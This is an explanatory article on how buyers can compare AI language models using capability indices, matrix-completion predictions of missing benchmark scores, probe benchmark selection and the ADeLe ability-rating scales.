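The meaning of a ten-point gap is also unclear. Epoch AI treats the scale as linear, so ten points should be equally impressive anywhere on it. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that these intervals come from the assumptions of the statistical model, as they do with IQ. It describes the index as a measure of the tendency to score highly on benchmarks, which is related to capability but isn't the same thing. A buyer can avoid the question of intervals by using the index only to rank models.

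### Four abilities from a nearly empty table

A single scale fits results poorly when some test-takers find easy what others find hard. Most people score very well on abstract puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many language models do the opposite. A 2026 extension of the ECI that includes human results therefore gives each test-taker four ability scores. Each benchmark has four loadings, which determine how much each ability counts towards the benchmark score, so a strong ability can make up for a weak one.

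The table of results is only 6% full, with about six scores for the average test-taker. Very different combinations of abilities and loadings fit so few scores equally well, and repeated runs of the program produced different sets of abilities. The runs produced the same set only after the researchers assumed that human experts were at least as good as skilled generalists on every ability, and that each new model in a product line was likely to improve on the previous one.

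The four resulting abilities were named fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. The four-ability version predicted left-out scores better than a single scale did. However, four of the ten final runs placed the human groups and 18 of the older or smaller models differently on the agentic scale.

The legacy scale shows how missing scores can produce a doubtful ability. The benchmarks that define it are old, and nobody had run them on a model released after about mid-2024. A current model's score on this scale therefore comes mainly from the assumption that newer models improve. The scale may reflect when people stopped using certain benchmarks as much as any skill the benchmarks share. It helps to know how many actual scores lie behind each number in a detailed profile built from a sparse table, because six scores, for example,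 are too few to estimate four abilities well.

### What one general factor means for model choice

If a single factor explained all the scores, a buyer could work out how capable a model the job needs and pick the cheapest one above that level. Models would rank the same on contracts as on code, so there would be no reason to use a different model for each.

Model Z has the highest average in the invented table and is the best at reading, translation and arithmetic, but model Y beats it at fixing code, by 82% to 71%. The general factor is also a poor guide for a buyer who needs a translator and can't afford Z. Models W, X and Y average 50, 60 and 70, but their translation scores are 62%, 64% and 62%. Paying more for Y would buy better arithmetic and code, but not better translation. Although the average accounts for 77% of the variance in the whole table, it doesn't help in comparing these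 three models on translation.

Real models with similar general ratings can differ in the same way. Maimon and colleagues compare two models rated 1322 and 1316 on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and find clearly different profiles across the study's eight factors.

The general factor is useful for drawing up a shortlist that leaves out models far too weak for the job or far more capable than it needs. Scores in the relevant field can then separate the rest. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* provides such scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. It keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general ECI, but estimates a model's capability only from its scores in that field. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as we would expect from a model with a general ECI of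 160. A field's score can be based on as few as two benchmarks, so a gap of a few points means little if the uncertainty intervals around the two scores overlap heavily.

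## Running a few benchmarks and predicting the rest

A new model usually has only a few published scores, so most of its row in the score matrix is empty. Since benchmark scores tend to be correlated, a buyer can run the model on a few benchmarks, known as *probe benchmarks*, and predict its scores on the others.

The simplest method is to predict one score from another with a straight line. In the invented table of models V to Z, all four columns have an average of 60 and the same spread, and reading and translation have a correlation of 0.91. If a new model scores 70 on reading, 10 points above average, the best straight-line prediction for translation is 60 + 0.91 × 10, or about 69. For fixing code, which has a correlation of only 0.53 with reading, the prediction is about 65, because a weaker correlation keeps the prediction closer to the average.

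Real score matrices are harder to use because most of their cells are empty, and two models rarely have the same cells filled. Statisticians call filling in the gaps *matrix completion*. Film services do it too when they use other customers' ratings to predict how someone would rate a film.

### How BenchPress fills in the gaps

Zeng and Papailiopoulos built a matrix completion method called BenchPress. They gathered scores from model announcements, technical reports and leaderboards into a table of 188 models and 316 benchmarks, with 7.6% of its cells filled. They merged near-duplicates, such as one model at two effort settings, because one is too easy to predict from the other. Then they dropped models with fewer than 15 scores and benchmarks with fewer than 8. The remaining table has 84 models, 133 benchmarks and 2,604 scores, which fill 23.3% of the cells.

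BenchPress predicts the missing scores in four steps:

1. **Stretch the ends of the scale.** A percentage score s becomes log(s / (100 − s)), its *logit*. A score of 50 becomes 0, 90 becomes 2.2 and 99 becomes 4.6. Strong models bunch together near 100%, and this step spreads them out. Going from 90 to 95 now counts nearly four times as much as going from 50 to 55.
2. **Put the benchmarks on one scale.** The program subtracts each benchmark's average and divides by its standard deviation. A model with a result of 1 is one standard deviation above average on that benchmark.
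3. **Fit the known results.** The program looks for numbers that make this formula match them as closely as possible:

   prediction = overall average + model offset + benchmark offset + (u₁ × v₁ + u₂ × v₂)

4. **Undo steps 2 and 1,** to turn the prediction back into a percentage.

The model offset in step 3 is how far the model's known results are above or below average. The overall average and the benchmark offset are both 0 because step 2 already set every benchmark's average to 0. The last part corrects for the model's particular strengths. Each model has its own u₁ and u₂, and each benchmark has its own v₁ and v₂. The program starts with random values, finds the best u's for the current v's, then the best v's for those u's, and repeats. A penalty on large values stops it from fitting every quirk of a model with few scores.

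Suppose a model is 0.9 standard deviations above average on the benchmarks it has taken. Its u's are 0.5 and 1.0, and the v's of the benchmark we want to predict are 0.2 and −0.6. The correction is 0.5 × 0.2 + 1.0 × (−0.6) = −0.5, so the prediction is 0.4 standard deviations above average. If the benchmark's logits have an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8, the predicted logit is 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is a score of 67%. Without the correction, the prediction would have been 75%.

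### Why the correction has two parts

The number of products in the correction is its *rank*, so BenchPress uses a rank-2 correction. Zeng and Papailiopoulos give two reasons for choosing rank 2.

They hid some of the known scores and predicted them with a simpler method at rank 1, rank 2, and so on. The error was lowest at rank 2 and rose at higher ranks, probably because the extra products fitted noise in the known scores. Rank 2 was still best when they took the newest 17 models out of the table and predicted each one separately. Without the logit step, though, ranks 1, 2 and 3 did about equally well in that test.

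They also applied principal component analysis to blocks of the table with no empty cells. Two components accounted for 91% to 98% of the variance in every block. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the blocks are small. The block with the most benchmarks has 13 but covers only six models, and five components can account for all the variance among any six models.

The first component measures general capability, and all 133 benchmarks have weights with the same sign on it. The second has long-document and coding benchmarks at one end, and web-search and competition mathematics benchmarks at the other. This doesn't establish that models have only two abilities, because two components may be the most that such a sparse table can support.

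### How accurate the predictions are

In the main test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores and predicted them from the other half and the rest of the table. BenchPress had a median error of 4.6 points, compared with about 10 points when they predicted each benchmark's average for every model. On a larger table from August 2026, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, its median error was 4.4 points.

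It also did better than simple guesses on tables compiled by other people. On HELM results, its median error was 2.9 points, compared with 4.1 for predicting each benchmark's median. On the results collected in *Every Eval Ever*, its median error was 2.9 points, compared with 7.0.

A buyer who runs only two or three benchmarks should expect larger errors, because the average model in the main test still had about 15 known scores after half were hidden. The test also covers only scores that someone chose to publish. If developers leave out benchmarks on which their models do badly, predictions for the missing scores could be too high. The table also mixes settings and evaluators, so a prediction estimates the score someone would publish, which may differ from the score a buyer would measure.

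BenchPress ordered pairs of models correctly 92.1% of the time when their scores on a benchmark were at least 5 points apart, and 83.8% of the time across all pairs. About three-quarters of the pairs were at least 5 points apart, which implies an accuracy of very roughly 56% for the closer pairs, not much better than guessing. The estimate is rough because both figures are medians across benchmarks. Buyers often have to choose between models that are this close. The predicted top tenth of a leaderboard typically contained 72% of the models that belonged there.

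Zeng and Papailiopoulos also asked GPT-5.5 to predict the same hidden scores, giving it the model's known scores and the results of the five most similar models. GPT-5.5's median error was 3.5 points, lower than BenchPress's, when they included the real names of the models and benchmarks. The error rose to 4.7 points, about the same as BenchPress's, when they replaced the names with labels such as "Benchmark A". The names may have helped because GPT-5.5's training data contained useful information about the models, or because it contained published scores. Memorized scores wouldn't help with a private benchmark or a model released after GPT-5.5's training.

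### Errors that include the known scores

Two further tests are closer to what a buyer would do, but their results look better than they should. In the first, Zeng and Papailiopoulos searched for the five probe benchmarks that best predict everything else. They started with the single best probe, then repeatedly added the one that reduced the error most. They did this once with all the benchmarks and once with only the cheap ones:

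| Candidates | Probes chosen | Reported median error |
|---|---|---|
| All benchmarks | GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces rating, MMLU-Pro, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.93 points |
| Low-cost benchmarks | GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, Aider Polyglot, MATH-500, AIME 2026 | 4.55 points |

Codeforces and Aider Polyglot test programming, and MATH-500 tests mathematics. Restricting the choice to cheap benchmarks reduced accuracy only slightly. Trying all 53,130 possible sets of five cheap benchmarks lowered the error only to 4.47 points.

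In the second test, they treated 27 models from 2025 as new and predicted their scores using only models released earlier. With one known score, the reported median error was 9.2 points. It fell to 4.8 with five known scores and to 2.6 with ten.

Both tests count the known scores as predictions with zero error. Suppose a model has 25 scores, of which 10 are known. The median of all 25 errors is the 13th smallest. Ten of them are zeros, so the median is only the third smallest of the 15 real errors, at about their 17th percentile. The results for individual models show how much this matters:

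| Model | Scores in the table | Error with 1 known | With 5 known | With 10 known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Beta | 21 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25 | 12.4 | 7.5 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 14.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 5.7 |

For Grok 3 Beta, the 0.5 is the smallest of its 11 real errors. Ten zeros have much less effect on the three models with the most scores, whose errors with ten known scores are 4 to 6 points. The main test counts only hidden scores, so its error of 4.6 points is the better guide to how accurately BenchPress predicts scores.

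The zeros matter less for the probe sets, since five benchmarks can supply at most 420 of the 2,604 scores. The bigger problem is that Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the probes using the same scores they tested them on, so some of the probes' success may be luck that won't carry over to new models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge this and recommend repeating the search whenever the table changes. The sets are also ageing. GPQA Diamond, which is in both, is no longer in the Intelligence Index.

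### Choosing the probes

*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) compares ways of choosing probes by testing them on models that were not used to make the choice. It predicts scores with the straight-line method from the start of this section, extended to several probes. The method treats the standardised scores as following a multivariate Gaussian distribution, the many-variable version of the bell curve, so it needs only each benchmark's average and spread and the correlations between benchmarks.

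A single probe that has a correlation of 0.90 with the target benchmark explains 0.90², or 81%, of the target's variance. For two probes, the formula is

variance explained = (r₁² + r₂² − 2 × r₁ × r₂ × r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²),

where r₁ and r₂ are the probes' correlations with the target and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. Suppose a second probe has a correlation of 0.80 with the target and 0.85 with the first probe. On its own, it would explain 64%. Added to the first, it raises the variance explained only from 81% to 81.4%, because it mostly repeats what the first probe has measured. A probe with a correlation of only 0.50 with the target, but 0.20 with the first probe, would raise it to 92%. The best second probe is often not the second-best probe.

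Smola compares several rules for choosing probes one at a time:

- *Explained variance* adds the probe that most increases the variance explained, summed over all the benchmarks.
- *Facility location* credits each benchmark only with its highest correlation with any one probe, and adds the probe that most increases the total. The name comes from the problem of opening a few depots so that every customer is near one.
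- *Entropy* adds the benchmark that the chosen probes predict worst.
- *Mutual information* adds the benchmark that shares the most information with the benchmarks not yet chosen, allowing for what the chosen probes already cover.

Entropy and mutual information come from research on where to place sensors. They did worse here because neither directly measures how accurately a probe predicts the other benchmarks. Choosing by entropy avoids duplicates, but it can lead to a benchmark that is unrelated to the others and so can't predict them. Choosing by mutual information tends to lead to a benchmark that the others together predict well, but which may predict them poorly by itself. On one table, the usual first choice by mutual information was the chat benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto. The other benchmarks together explained an estimated 95% of the variance in its scores, but it explained only 17%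 of the variance in theirs, compared with 53% for the astronomy questions from MMLU.

Smola used 11 score matrices, repeatedly setting aside a tenth of the models and choosing the probes from the rest. These are the shares of variance explained with five probes on four of the matrices:

| Score matrix | Cells filled | Facility location | Explained variance | Mutual information | Entropy | Random probes |
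|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU's 57 subjects | 100% | 92% | 92% | 91% | 91% | 89% |
| Text-embedding tasks | 77% | 77% | 79% | 77% | 75% | 74% |
| Nine leaderboards combined | 31% | 61% | 59% | 47% | 50% | 56% |
| Early BenchPress table | 34% | 5% | −9% | −6% | −30% | 12% |

Smola made 32 comparisons across the 11 matrices, with three, five or ten probes. Facility location was significantly better than mutual information in 15 and significantly worse in none, and the counts against entropy were the same. Facility location was about as good as explained variance. Smola recommends it because it needs only pairwise correlations and the user can see which probe stands in for each benchmark.

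On the fuller tables, random probes did nearly as well as carefully chosen ones. Careful choice helps most when the buyer can run only one or two probes. With a single probe, the one chosen by facility location explained 86% of the variance on MMLU, compared with 75% for a random one.

The last row of the table shows that predictions from public scores can fail. It uses an earlier BenchPress table with 83 models and 49 benchmarks. No rule was significantly better than random choice on this earlier table, and most predictions were worse than using the averages. The explained-variance rule should have explained 76% of the variance, based on the estimated correlations, but it explained −9%. Too few models had scores on the same benchmarks for the correlations to be reliable.

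Zeng and Papailiopoulos, by contrast, conclude that the choice of probes matters far more than their number. Smola used a smaller table and a simpler prediction method than they did. Variance explained also depends on squared errors, so a few terrible predictions can lower it sharply while barely changing a median. Smola's result therefore doesn't contradict the 4.6-point error, but it is a good reason to doubt that the two published probe sets will beat other sensible choices on new models.

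A good set of probes also works only for the kinds of benchmark it was chosen to predict. When Smola left a group of benchmarks out of the selection, the chosen probes predicted that group no better than random probes did. Someone who needs a model for legal work should therefore include legal benchmarks in the table before choosing probes.

### Allowing for cost

Choosing probes by explained variance per dollar can give a poor result when their costs differ. Suppose a probe with a correlation of 0.90 costs $250, one with 0.80 costs $50, and the buyer has $250. The $50 probe explains more variance per dollar, but buying it leaves too little money for the other. The buyer then explains 64% of the variance, while the $250 probe would have explained 81%. Smola's method avoids this by comparing the probes selected per dollar with the best single probe the buyer can afford, and keeping whichever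 option explains more variance.

Smola tested this method on MMLU with a limit of 1% of the questions. Facility location that took into account the number of questions in each subject explained 84% of the variance, compared with 71% for random choice. When facility location ignored the number of questions in ranking the subjects, it explained only 37%.

### When to trust a prediction

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 16 factors that might affect BenchPress's accuracy. Predictions were more accurate for benchmarks that many models had been run on, and for models that already had many scores. They were also more accurate when the table contained a strongly correlated benchmark, a model with a similar profile, and recent models. They were less accurate for weaker models and for benchmarks with widely spread scores.

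Removing every benchmark in the same category as the target didn't detectably increase the prediction error, but removing benchmarks strongly correlated with the target did. A mathematics benchmark is therefore not necessarily the best predictor of results on another mathematics benchmark.

Two benchmarks can also correlate highly just because of which models were tested on both. GDPval, which tests professional work, and WideSearch, which tests web research, have a correlation of 0.99 in the BenchPress table. Only five models have scores on both, all of them frontier models whose ranking largely follows their general capability. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that the high correlation doesn't make one benchmark a good predictor of the other.

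BenchPress rates the reliability of each prediction by the amount of data behind it and how closely several other prediction methods agree. Among the fifth of predictions that it rated most reliable, the median error was 1.8 points. It also turns the rating into an interval, using the errors on other hidden scores to set the width. The 90% intervals are about 27 points wide, so a predicted score of 70% has an interval from roughly 56% to 84%. They are this wide because some errors are far larger than the overall median of 4.6 points.

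Predictions get more precise as more models are scored on the target benchmark, but the gains shrink. In an experiment on 23 benchmarks, increasing the number of models with known scores from 5 to 20 narrowed the 80% interval from 32 points to 23. Most of that narrowing came from the first five added models.

### Using documents or a pretrained network

When a new model has only one or two scores, descriptions of it may help predict the rest. *STAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines matrix completion with documents about each model and benchmark, which it converts into numbers that the matrix completion step can use. A language model then compares the matrix completion's prediction with the scores of related and similar models, and suggests a correction and a level of confidence. STAR multiplies the correction by the confidence and adds the result to the prediction.

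The tests of STAR covered 28 benchmarks and 285 models that handle images as well as text. For 91 newer models with an average of 1.4 known scores each, STAR's mean error was 5.7 points, compared with 8.2 for ordinary matrix completion. Adding the documents alone reduced the error to 6.5, and the language model's corrections reduced it to 5.7. With about 17 known scores per model, STAR's error was 4.0 points and matrix completion's was 5.0, so the extra information helped less.

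STAR can also predict scores on a benchmark that no model in the table has been tested on. On a mathematics benchmark, its mean error was 11 points, compared with 40 for ordinary matrix completion. The comparison favors STAR because ordinary matrix completion has no scores to use in an empty column. The test also included models released before the language model's training data ended, so the language model might have reproduced some of their scores from that data, which filters on the documents wouldn't prevent.

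Wang and colleagues also report failures. STAR predicted that a small Sony model would score 41% on a test of Chinese culture, but it scored 26%. The language model had lowered the prediction by 6 points because Sony lacked experience with Chinese, but that reduction was far too small. The written explanation is useful for checking the reasoning, but it can be sensible even when the prediction is wrong.

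MatrixFormer takes a different approach. Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, trained a neural network on more than a million artificial tables with missing cells. It can then fill in a new table without further training. They compared it with Smola's prediction method on the four matrices shown earlier, giving both methods the same 15 probes. These are the errors in standard deviations:

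| Score matrix | MatrixFormer | Smola's prediction method |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU's 57 subjects | 0.290 | 0.271 |
| Text-embedding tasks | 0.405 | 0.401 |
| Nine leaderboards combined | 0.608 | 0.717 |
| Early BenchPress table | 0.907 | 1.179 |

MatrixFormer was better on the two sparse tables and about the same or slightly worse on the two fuller ones. On the early BenchPress table, Smola's method had about the same error as always predicting the average, and MatrixFormer's error was still 0.9 standard deviations. Many of the models in that table had scores on only some of the 15 probes, which made the task harder. Saha and colleagues didn't compare MatrixFormer with the BenchPress method itself, so it isn't clear which one a buyer with a sparse table should use.

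### A procedure for a new model and a fixed budget

Predicting a benchmark score makes sense mainly when running part of the benchmark would cost too much. If a model gets 70% of a benchmark's questions right, its score on a random 45 of them has a standard error of 6.8 points and a median error of about 4.6 points, the same as BenchPress's predictions. Running 45 questions from a question-and-answer benchmark is cheap, so it is usually better than predicting the score. Prediction is more useful for agentic benchmarks with expensive tasks, for benchmarks the buyer can't access, and for estimating dozens of scores at once.

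When prediction is worthwhile, these steps use the budget sensibly:

1. **Choose the target benchmarks.** Pick the ones most like the job, and set aside enough money to run the most important one, or part of it, on two or three finalists.
2. **Build the table.** Include recent models similar to the new one, with settings as consistent as possible. Every target benchmark needs scores from many of these models. Eight is the minimum BenchPress accepts, and 20 would be much better.
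3. **Choose the probes.** Leave out benchmarks on which good models all score about the same, and ignore correlations based on only a handful of models. Add probes according to how much they improve the predictions per dollar, and check whether one expensive probe would do better than several cheap ones.
4. **Rehearse on recent models.** Treat each recent model as new, hide all its scores except those on the probes, and predict the rest using only older models. Count only the hidden scores. If the predictions aren't clearly better than each benchmark's average, spend the money on running the target benchmarks instead. If random probes do just as well, use the cheapest ones.
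5. **Run the probes on the new model,** with the same settings as in the table.
6. **Add a margin of error.** Take it from the rehearsal. With 20 rehearsal models, the second-largest error on a benchmark is a reasonable margin for a 90% interval, as long as the new model resembles them.
7. **Narrow the field.** Drop the new model if even the top of its interval is too low for the job. If it could still be the best choice, use the money set aside in step 1 to run it and its closest rivals on the most important target benchmark.

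## Rating models and tasks on the same scales

Most of the prediction methods so far need other models' scores on the target benchmark, which don't exist for a company's own contracts or support tickets. ADeLe, the battery of rated items that Zhou and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026, needs only the text of the task. A language model reads each item and rates how much of each ability the item requires. ADeLe measures a model's abilities on the same scales, so a buyer can compare what the task needs with what the model can do.

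### The 18 scales

These are the scales, each running from 0 to 5+:

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Cognitive (11) | Attention; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one does and doesn't know; understanding other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Applied sciences, including law, medicine and business; everyday knowledge; formal sciences, such as mathematics; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities |
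| Extraneous (2) | Atypicality; volume |

The cognitive scales come from an earlier list of 14 abilities, based on research on people, animals and AI. Zhou and colleagues dropped the abilities that don't apply to text, such as hearing, and split some of the others.

The extraneous scales cover features that make an item harder without requiring more skill. If a model gets each of ten easy sums right 95% of the time, it will get all ten right only about 60% of the time. The set of ten needs no more quantitative reasoning than a single sum, so the difference falls under ADeLe's volume scale, which is based on how long a competent person would take. Atypicality is how unlikely the item, or one like it, is to have appeared in textbooks or on websites. A model may have memorised the answer to a typical item.

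A separate figure, unguessability, is the percentage chance that a random guess will fail. It is 75 for a question with four options.

Rating volume separately from reasoning can change how we interpret a model's failure. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found that reasoning models collapse on puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi as the number of discs grows, and took this as evidence that they can't really reason. Zhou and colleagues rated the puzzles and found that adding discs mainly raises volume, while the demand for reasoning stays at roughly 2 to 4. On their account, the models fail because a longer solution gives them more chances to make a mistake.

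### What a level means

Each scale has a rubric that describes the ability and each level, with three example items per level. These items, shortened here, show the range:

| Item | Scale | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Miranda enlarges a picture 4 cm wide and 6 cm long until it is 10 cm wide. How long is it now? | Formal sciences | 2 |
| Given a short biography of an Estonian politician, which post did he hold after foreign minister? | Everyday knowledge | 3 |
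| Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. Anne moves it to a box. Where will Sally look? | Understanding other minds | 4 |
| Every A is a B, some Bs are Cs, no C is a D, and every D is an E. How are A and E related? | Logical reasoning | 4 |
| Which manual therapy suits a patient with back pain whose breast cancer has spread to the bone? | Applied sciences | 5 |
| Can a polynomial with whole-number coefficients pick out exactly the numbers that aren't perfect squares? | Quantitative reasoning | 5 |

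The levels for the marble and the A-to-E puzzle are the researchers' own illustrations. For the other four, human raters and GPT-4o agreed on the level.

On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. To make the scales comparable, Zhou and colleagues used the rule of thumb that each step up should cut the share of people who can solve an item by a factor of ten. Nearly everyone should be able to solve an item at level 1, one person in 10 at level 2, and one in 1,000 at level 4.

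However, the ratings come from reading the items, not from counting how many people solve them, and some are clearly far off the rule. For example, most children can pass the marble test by about age five. A level of 4 for understanding other minds may therefore be much easier than a level of 4 for logic, so a profile is weak evidence that a model is better at one than the other. Comparing two models on the same scale avoids this problem.

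### How GPT-4o rated the items

GPT-4o rated all 16,108 items on all 18 scales, for a total of 289,944 ratings. Each prompt contained one rubric and one item, and GPT-4o had to reason step by step before choosing a level.

To check the ratings, five of the researchers rated 50 items per scale, with three people rating each item. They discussed any item on which their ratings differed by two levels or more, and settled the rest by majority vote. They measured agreement with an index that is 1 when raters agree completely and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. It averaged 0.83 among the people before discussion. Between GPT-4o and the levels they settled on, it averaged 0.86 and was lowest for applied sciences, at 0.75. Researchers usually consider anything above 0.7 good.

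GPT-4o still made some large errors. Human raters gave a question about the results of fertilisation a 0 for applied sciences, presumably because it is basic biology, while GPT-4o gave it a 4. Across the 900 items they checked, Zhou and colleagues report no case in which GPT-4o's rating was two or more levels too low, so its worst errors were overestimates.

### From answers to an ability level

The items come from 63 tasks in the 20 benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues chose benchmarks on which models like GPT-4 scored below 75%, and left out tasks with long answers or several valid ones. They began with 21,996 items and removed those that GPT-4o judged to have wrong answers or to be subjective or ambiguous, as well as those on which two grading models disagreed about whether GPT-4o's answer was right.

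A model's profile has 18 ability levels, one per scale. This is how they found Llama-3.1-405B's level for natural sciences:

1. **Select the items.** Keep an item only if none of its other ratings is higher than its rating for natural sciences. This is the *dominant-slice rule*, and it left 3,785 items.
2. **Find the success rate at each level.** The model got fewer than 40% of the level-5 items right, and more at lower levels.
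3. **Fit a curve.** An S-shaped curve through these success rates gives the chance of success at any level, including levels between whole numbers.
4. **Find where the curve crosses 50%.** For this model, it was 4.3.

The model will therefore fail some items below level 4.3 and solve some above it.

The dominant-slice rule prevents other abilities from distorting the result. Suppose a physics problem needs level-2 knowledge of natural sciences but level-5 mathematics. A model that fails it probably lacks the mathematics, so the failure shouldn't lower its score for natural sciences. Items that require only one ability would be ideal, but hardly any exist.

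The rule allows ties, so an item rated 4 for both logic and formal sciences counts towards both. The item counts on the paper's charts add up to about 50,600, so the average item counts towards three abilities. Because they share items, the 18 numbers in a profile are less independent than they look.

The curve also depends on an imaginary point that Zhou and colleagues add at level 20, where they assume that every model fails. They give this point half the total weight in the fit. It has little effect for a model like Llama-3.1-405B, whose ability is within the range of the items. But some of the strongest models get more than half of the level-5 items right on certain scales, so their estimated abilities are above 5, where there are no items. These estimates depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

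A model's profile depends only on its own answers, so it can't change when new models are added to the comparison, unlike results from factor analysis or the Epoch Capabilities Index. To profile a new model, you run it on the full battery or on a reduced version with 6,179 items, which gives nearly the same profiles. Zhou and colleagues recommend the full battery for final results.

### What the profiles of 15 models showed

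Zhou and colleagues profiled six OpenAI models, from Babbage-002 to o1, five Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, and four small reasoning models from DeepSeek. The DeepSeek models are *distilled*, meaning they were trained on the output of a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1.

Knowledge depended mostly on size, with the largest models scoring highest on the knowledge scales and the small and distilled ones scoring lower. The models with reasoning training, OpenAI's o1 models and the distilled DeepSeek models, were clearly better at logical and quantitative reasoning, identifying relevant information, and understanding other minds. These gains appeared even in a distilled model with 7 billion parameters, although distillation seemed to work badly for spatial reasoning.

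Llama-3.1-405B got 68% of the battery right, and the distilled DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters got 70%. Someone who looked only at those averages might choose the smaller model because it is cheaper to run. That could be a good choice for logic puzzles but a poor one for answering factual questions from memory, where size matters more.

Part of the advantage of reasoning models may come from the test conditions. The reasoning models could write up to 16,384 tokens per answer, while the others had a limit of 2,000. The ordinary models also wrote out their working, so some may have reached the limit on long problems. But o1 ran at its low effort setting, so the results may understate its ability.

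Increasing model size brought smaller gains among the largest models. In the Llama and DeepSeek families, the largest model scored only slightly higher than the second-largest on most abilities. But the two largest Llama models come from different releases, and the largest DeepSeek model is only about twice the size of the next one, so this is weak evidence of a general limit.

The profiles can also explain sudden drops in a score. The 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, for example, scored 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH but only 13.3% on the hard half. According to Zhou and colleagues, the hard half has many more items at level 4 for reasoning, which is close to this model's limit. The model's chance of success falls fastest near that limit, so a modest increase in difficulty lowers its score by many points. A much stronger or much weaker model may lose fewer than 10 points.

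### Comparing a profile with an item

The simplest way to make a prediction is to look for an ability that falls short. Zhou and colleagues give an example with four abilities. The percentages in the last row are added here, using the standard S-shaped curve, 1 / (1 + exp(demand − ability)):

| | Ability 1 | Ability 2 | Ability 3 | Ability 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
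| Item's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference | +1 | −2 | +3 | +2 |
| Chance of success on this ability alone | 73% | 12% | 95% | 88% |

We should expect the model to fail, because its second ability is two levels too low. Its surplus in the third ability doesn't help, just as knowing history well doesn't help someone who can't read the exam paper. We could instead choose a model with more of the second ability or change the task to need less of it.

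Turning this into a single probability is harder. The average of the four chances is 67%, which hides the shortfall. The geometric mean (multiply the four numbers and take the fourth root) gives low values more influence, but is still 52%. Multiplying them without taking a root gives 7%, but with 18 abilities this method would predict failure on almost every task.

Zhou and colleagues tested several kinds of average on the whole battery, taking into account the chance of a lucky guess. The best was a compromise between the plain average and the geometric mean. Its AUROC was 0.76, so it ranked a success above a failure about three times in four. But it was poorly calibrated, with predicted chances of success off by about 11 percentage points on average. The profile is therefore reasonably good for judging which items a model is more likely to fail, but not for estimating its exact chance of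 success.

### Predicting with an assessor

For better predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained an *assessor* for each model, a separate program that predicts whether that model will get an item right. The assessor is a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the item's ratings, such as whether its logic level is above 3, and the forest averages the trees' predictions. Training an assessor on the model's results from the battery takes about four seconds.

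The assessor doesn't use the 18 ability levels. It learns patterns linking the item ratings to success, including combinations of demands that the profile leaves out. Its accuracy is therefore evidence that the ratings are useful, but not that the numbers on the radial chart are right.

Zhou and colleagues compared it with two assessors that work from the text of the question. One is also a random forest, but it uses word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The other is Llama-3.1-8B with extra training, which took about 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model. They tested all three on new items from familiar tasks, on tasks they had left out of the training, and on whole benchmarks they had left out. These are the AUROCs, averaged across the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones, with the calibration error in brackets:

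| Assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest on ADeLe ratings | 0.84 (1 point) | 0.81 (2 points) | 0.75 (4 points) |
| Llama-3.1-8B with extra training | 0.84 (4 points) | 0.79 (8 points) | 0.69 (12 points) |
| Random forest on word embeddings | 0.81 (3 points) | 0.74 (5 points) | 0.48 (11 points) |

On familiar tasks, the ratings rank items no better than the Llama assessor, which takes far more compute, but they are better calibrated. Their advantage grows as the items become less familiar. The word-based assessor does slightly worse than guessing on new benchmarks, probably because it learned which topics a model did badly on, and those associations didn't hold elsewhere. A rating for logic, by contrast, means much the same in a chemistry question as in a legal one.

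The last column is usually the closest match to a buyer's own task. In that column, the AUROC was 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.82 for Llama-3.1-405B, but only 0.68 to 0.73 for the six reasoning models. The lower figures are more relevant because most leading models now reason before they answer.

The ADeLe Team write in a summary for Microsoft Research that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That figure closely matches the two models' AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 on familiar tasks. If the figure comes from these AUROCs, it isn't the share of correct predictions, and it doesn't apply to unfamiliar tasks.

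To use an assessor on a new task, a buyer would have a language model rate a few hundred real items, then average the assessor's predicted chances of success. If the chances for four items are 90%, 80%, 60% and 30%, the expected score is 65%. Good calibration matters more here than a high AUROC, because errors on single items partly cancel out in the average. But the 4-point calibration error is an average across many benchmarks, so the error on any one task could be much larger.

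### Are 18 scales better than one?

Many of the ratings are correlated. Two pairs of scales have correlations above 0.8, and both pairs include the learning and abstraction scale. If the items that need a lot of abstraction also need a lot of logic, we can't tell from a model's failures on them which ability it lacks.

Zhou and colleagues reply that two scales are redundant only if no item could be high on one and low on the other. Such items can exist even when the scales have a correlation of 0.8, and Zhou and colleagues blame the existing benchmarks for containing so few. That is a fair defence of the scales, but it doesn't help someone interpreting a profile based on the current battery.

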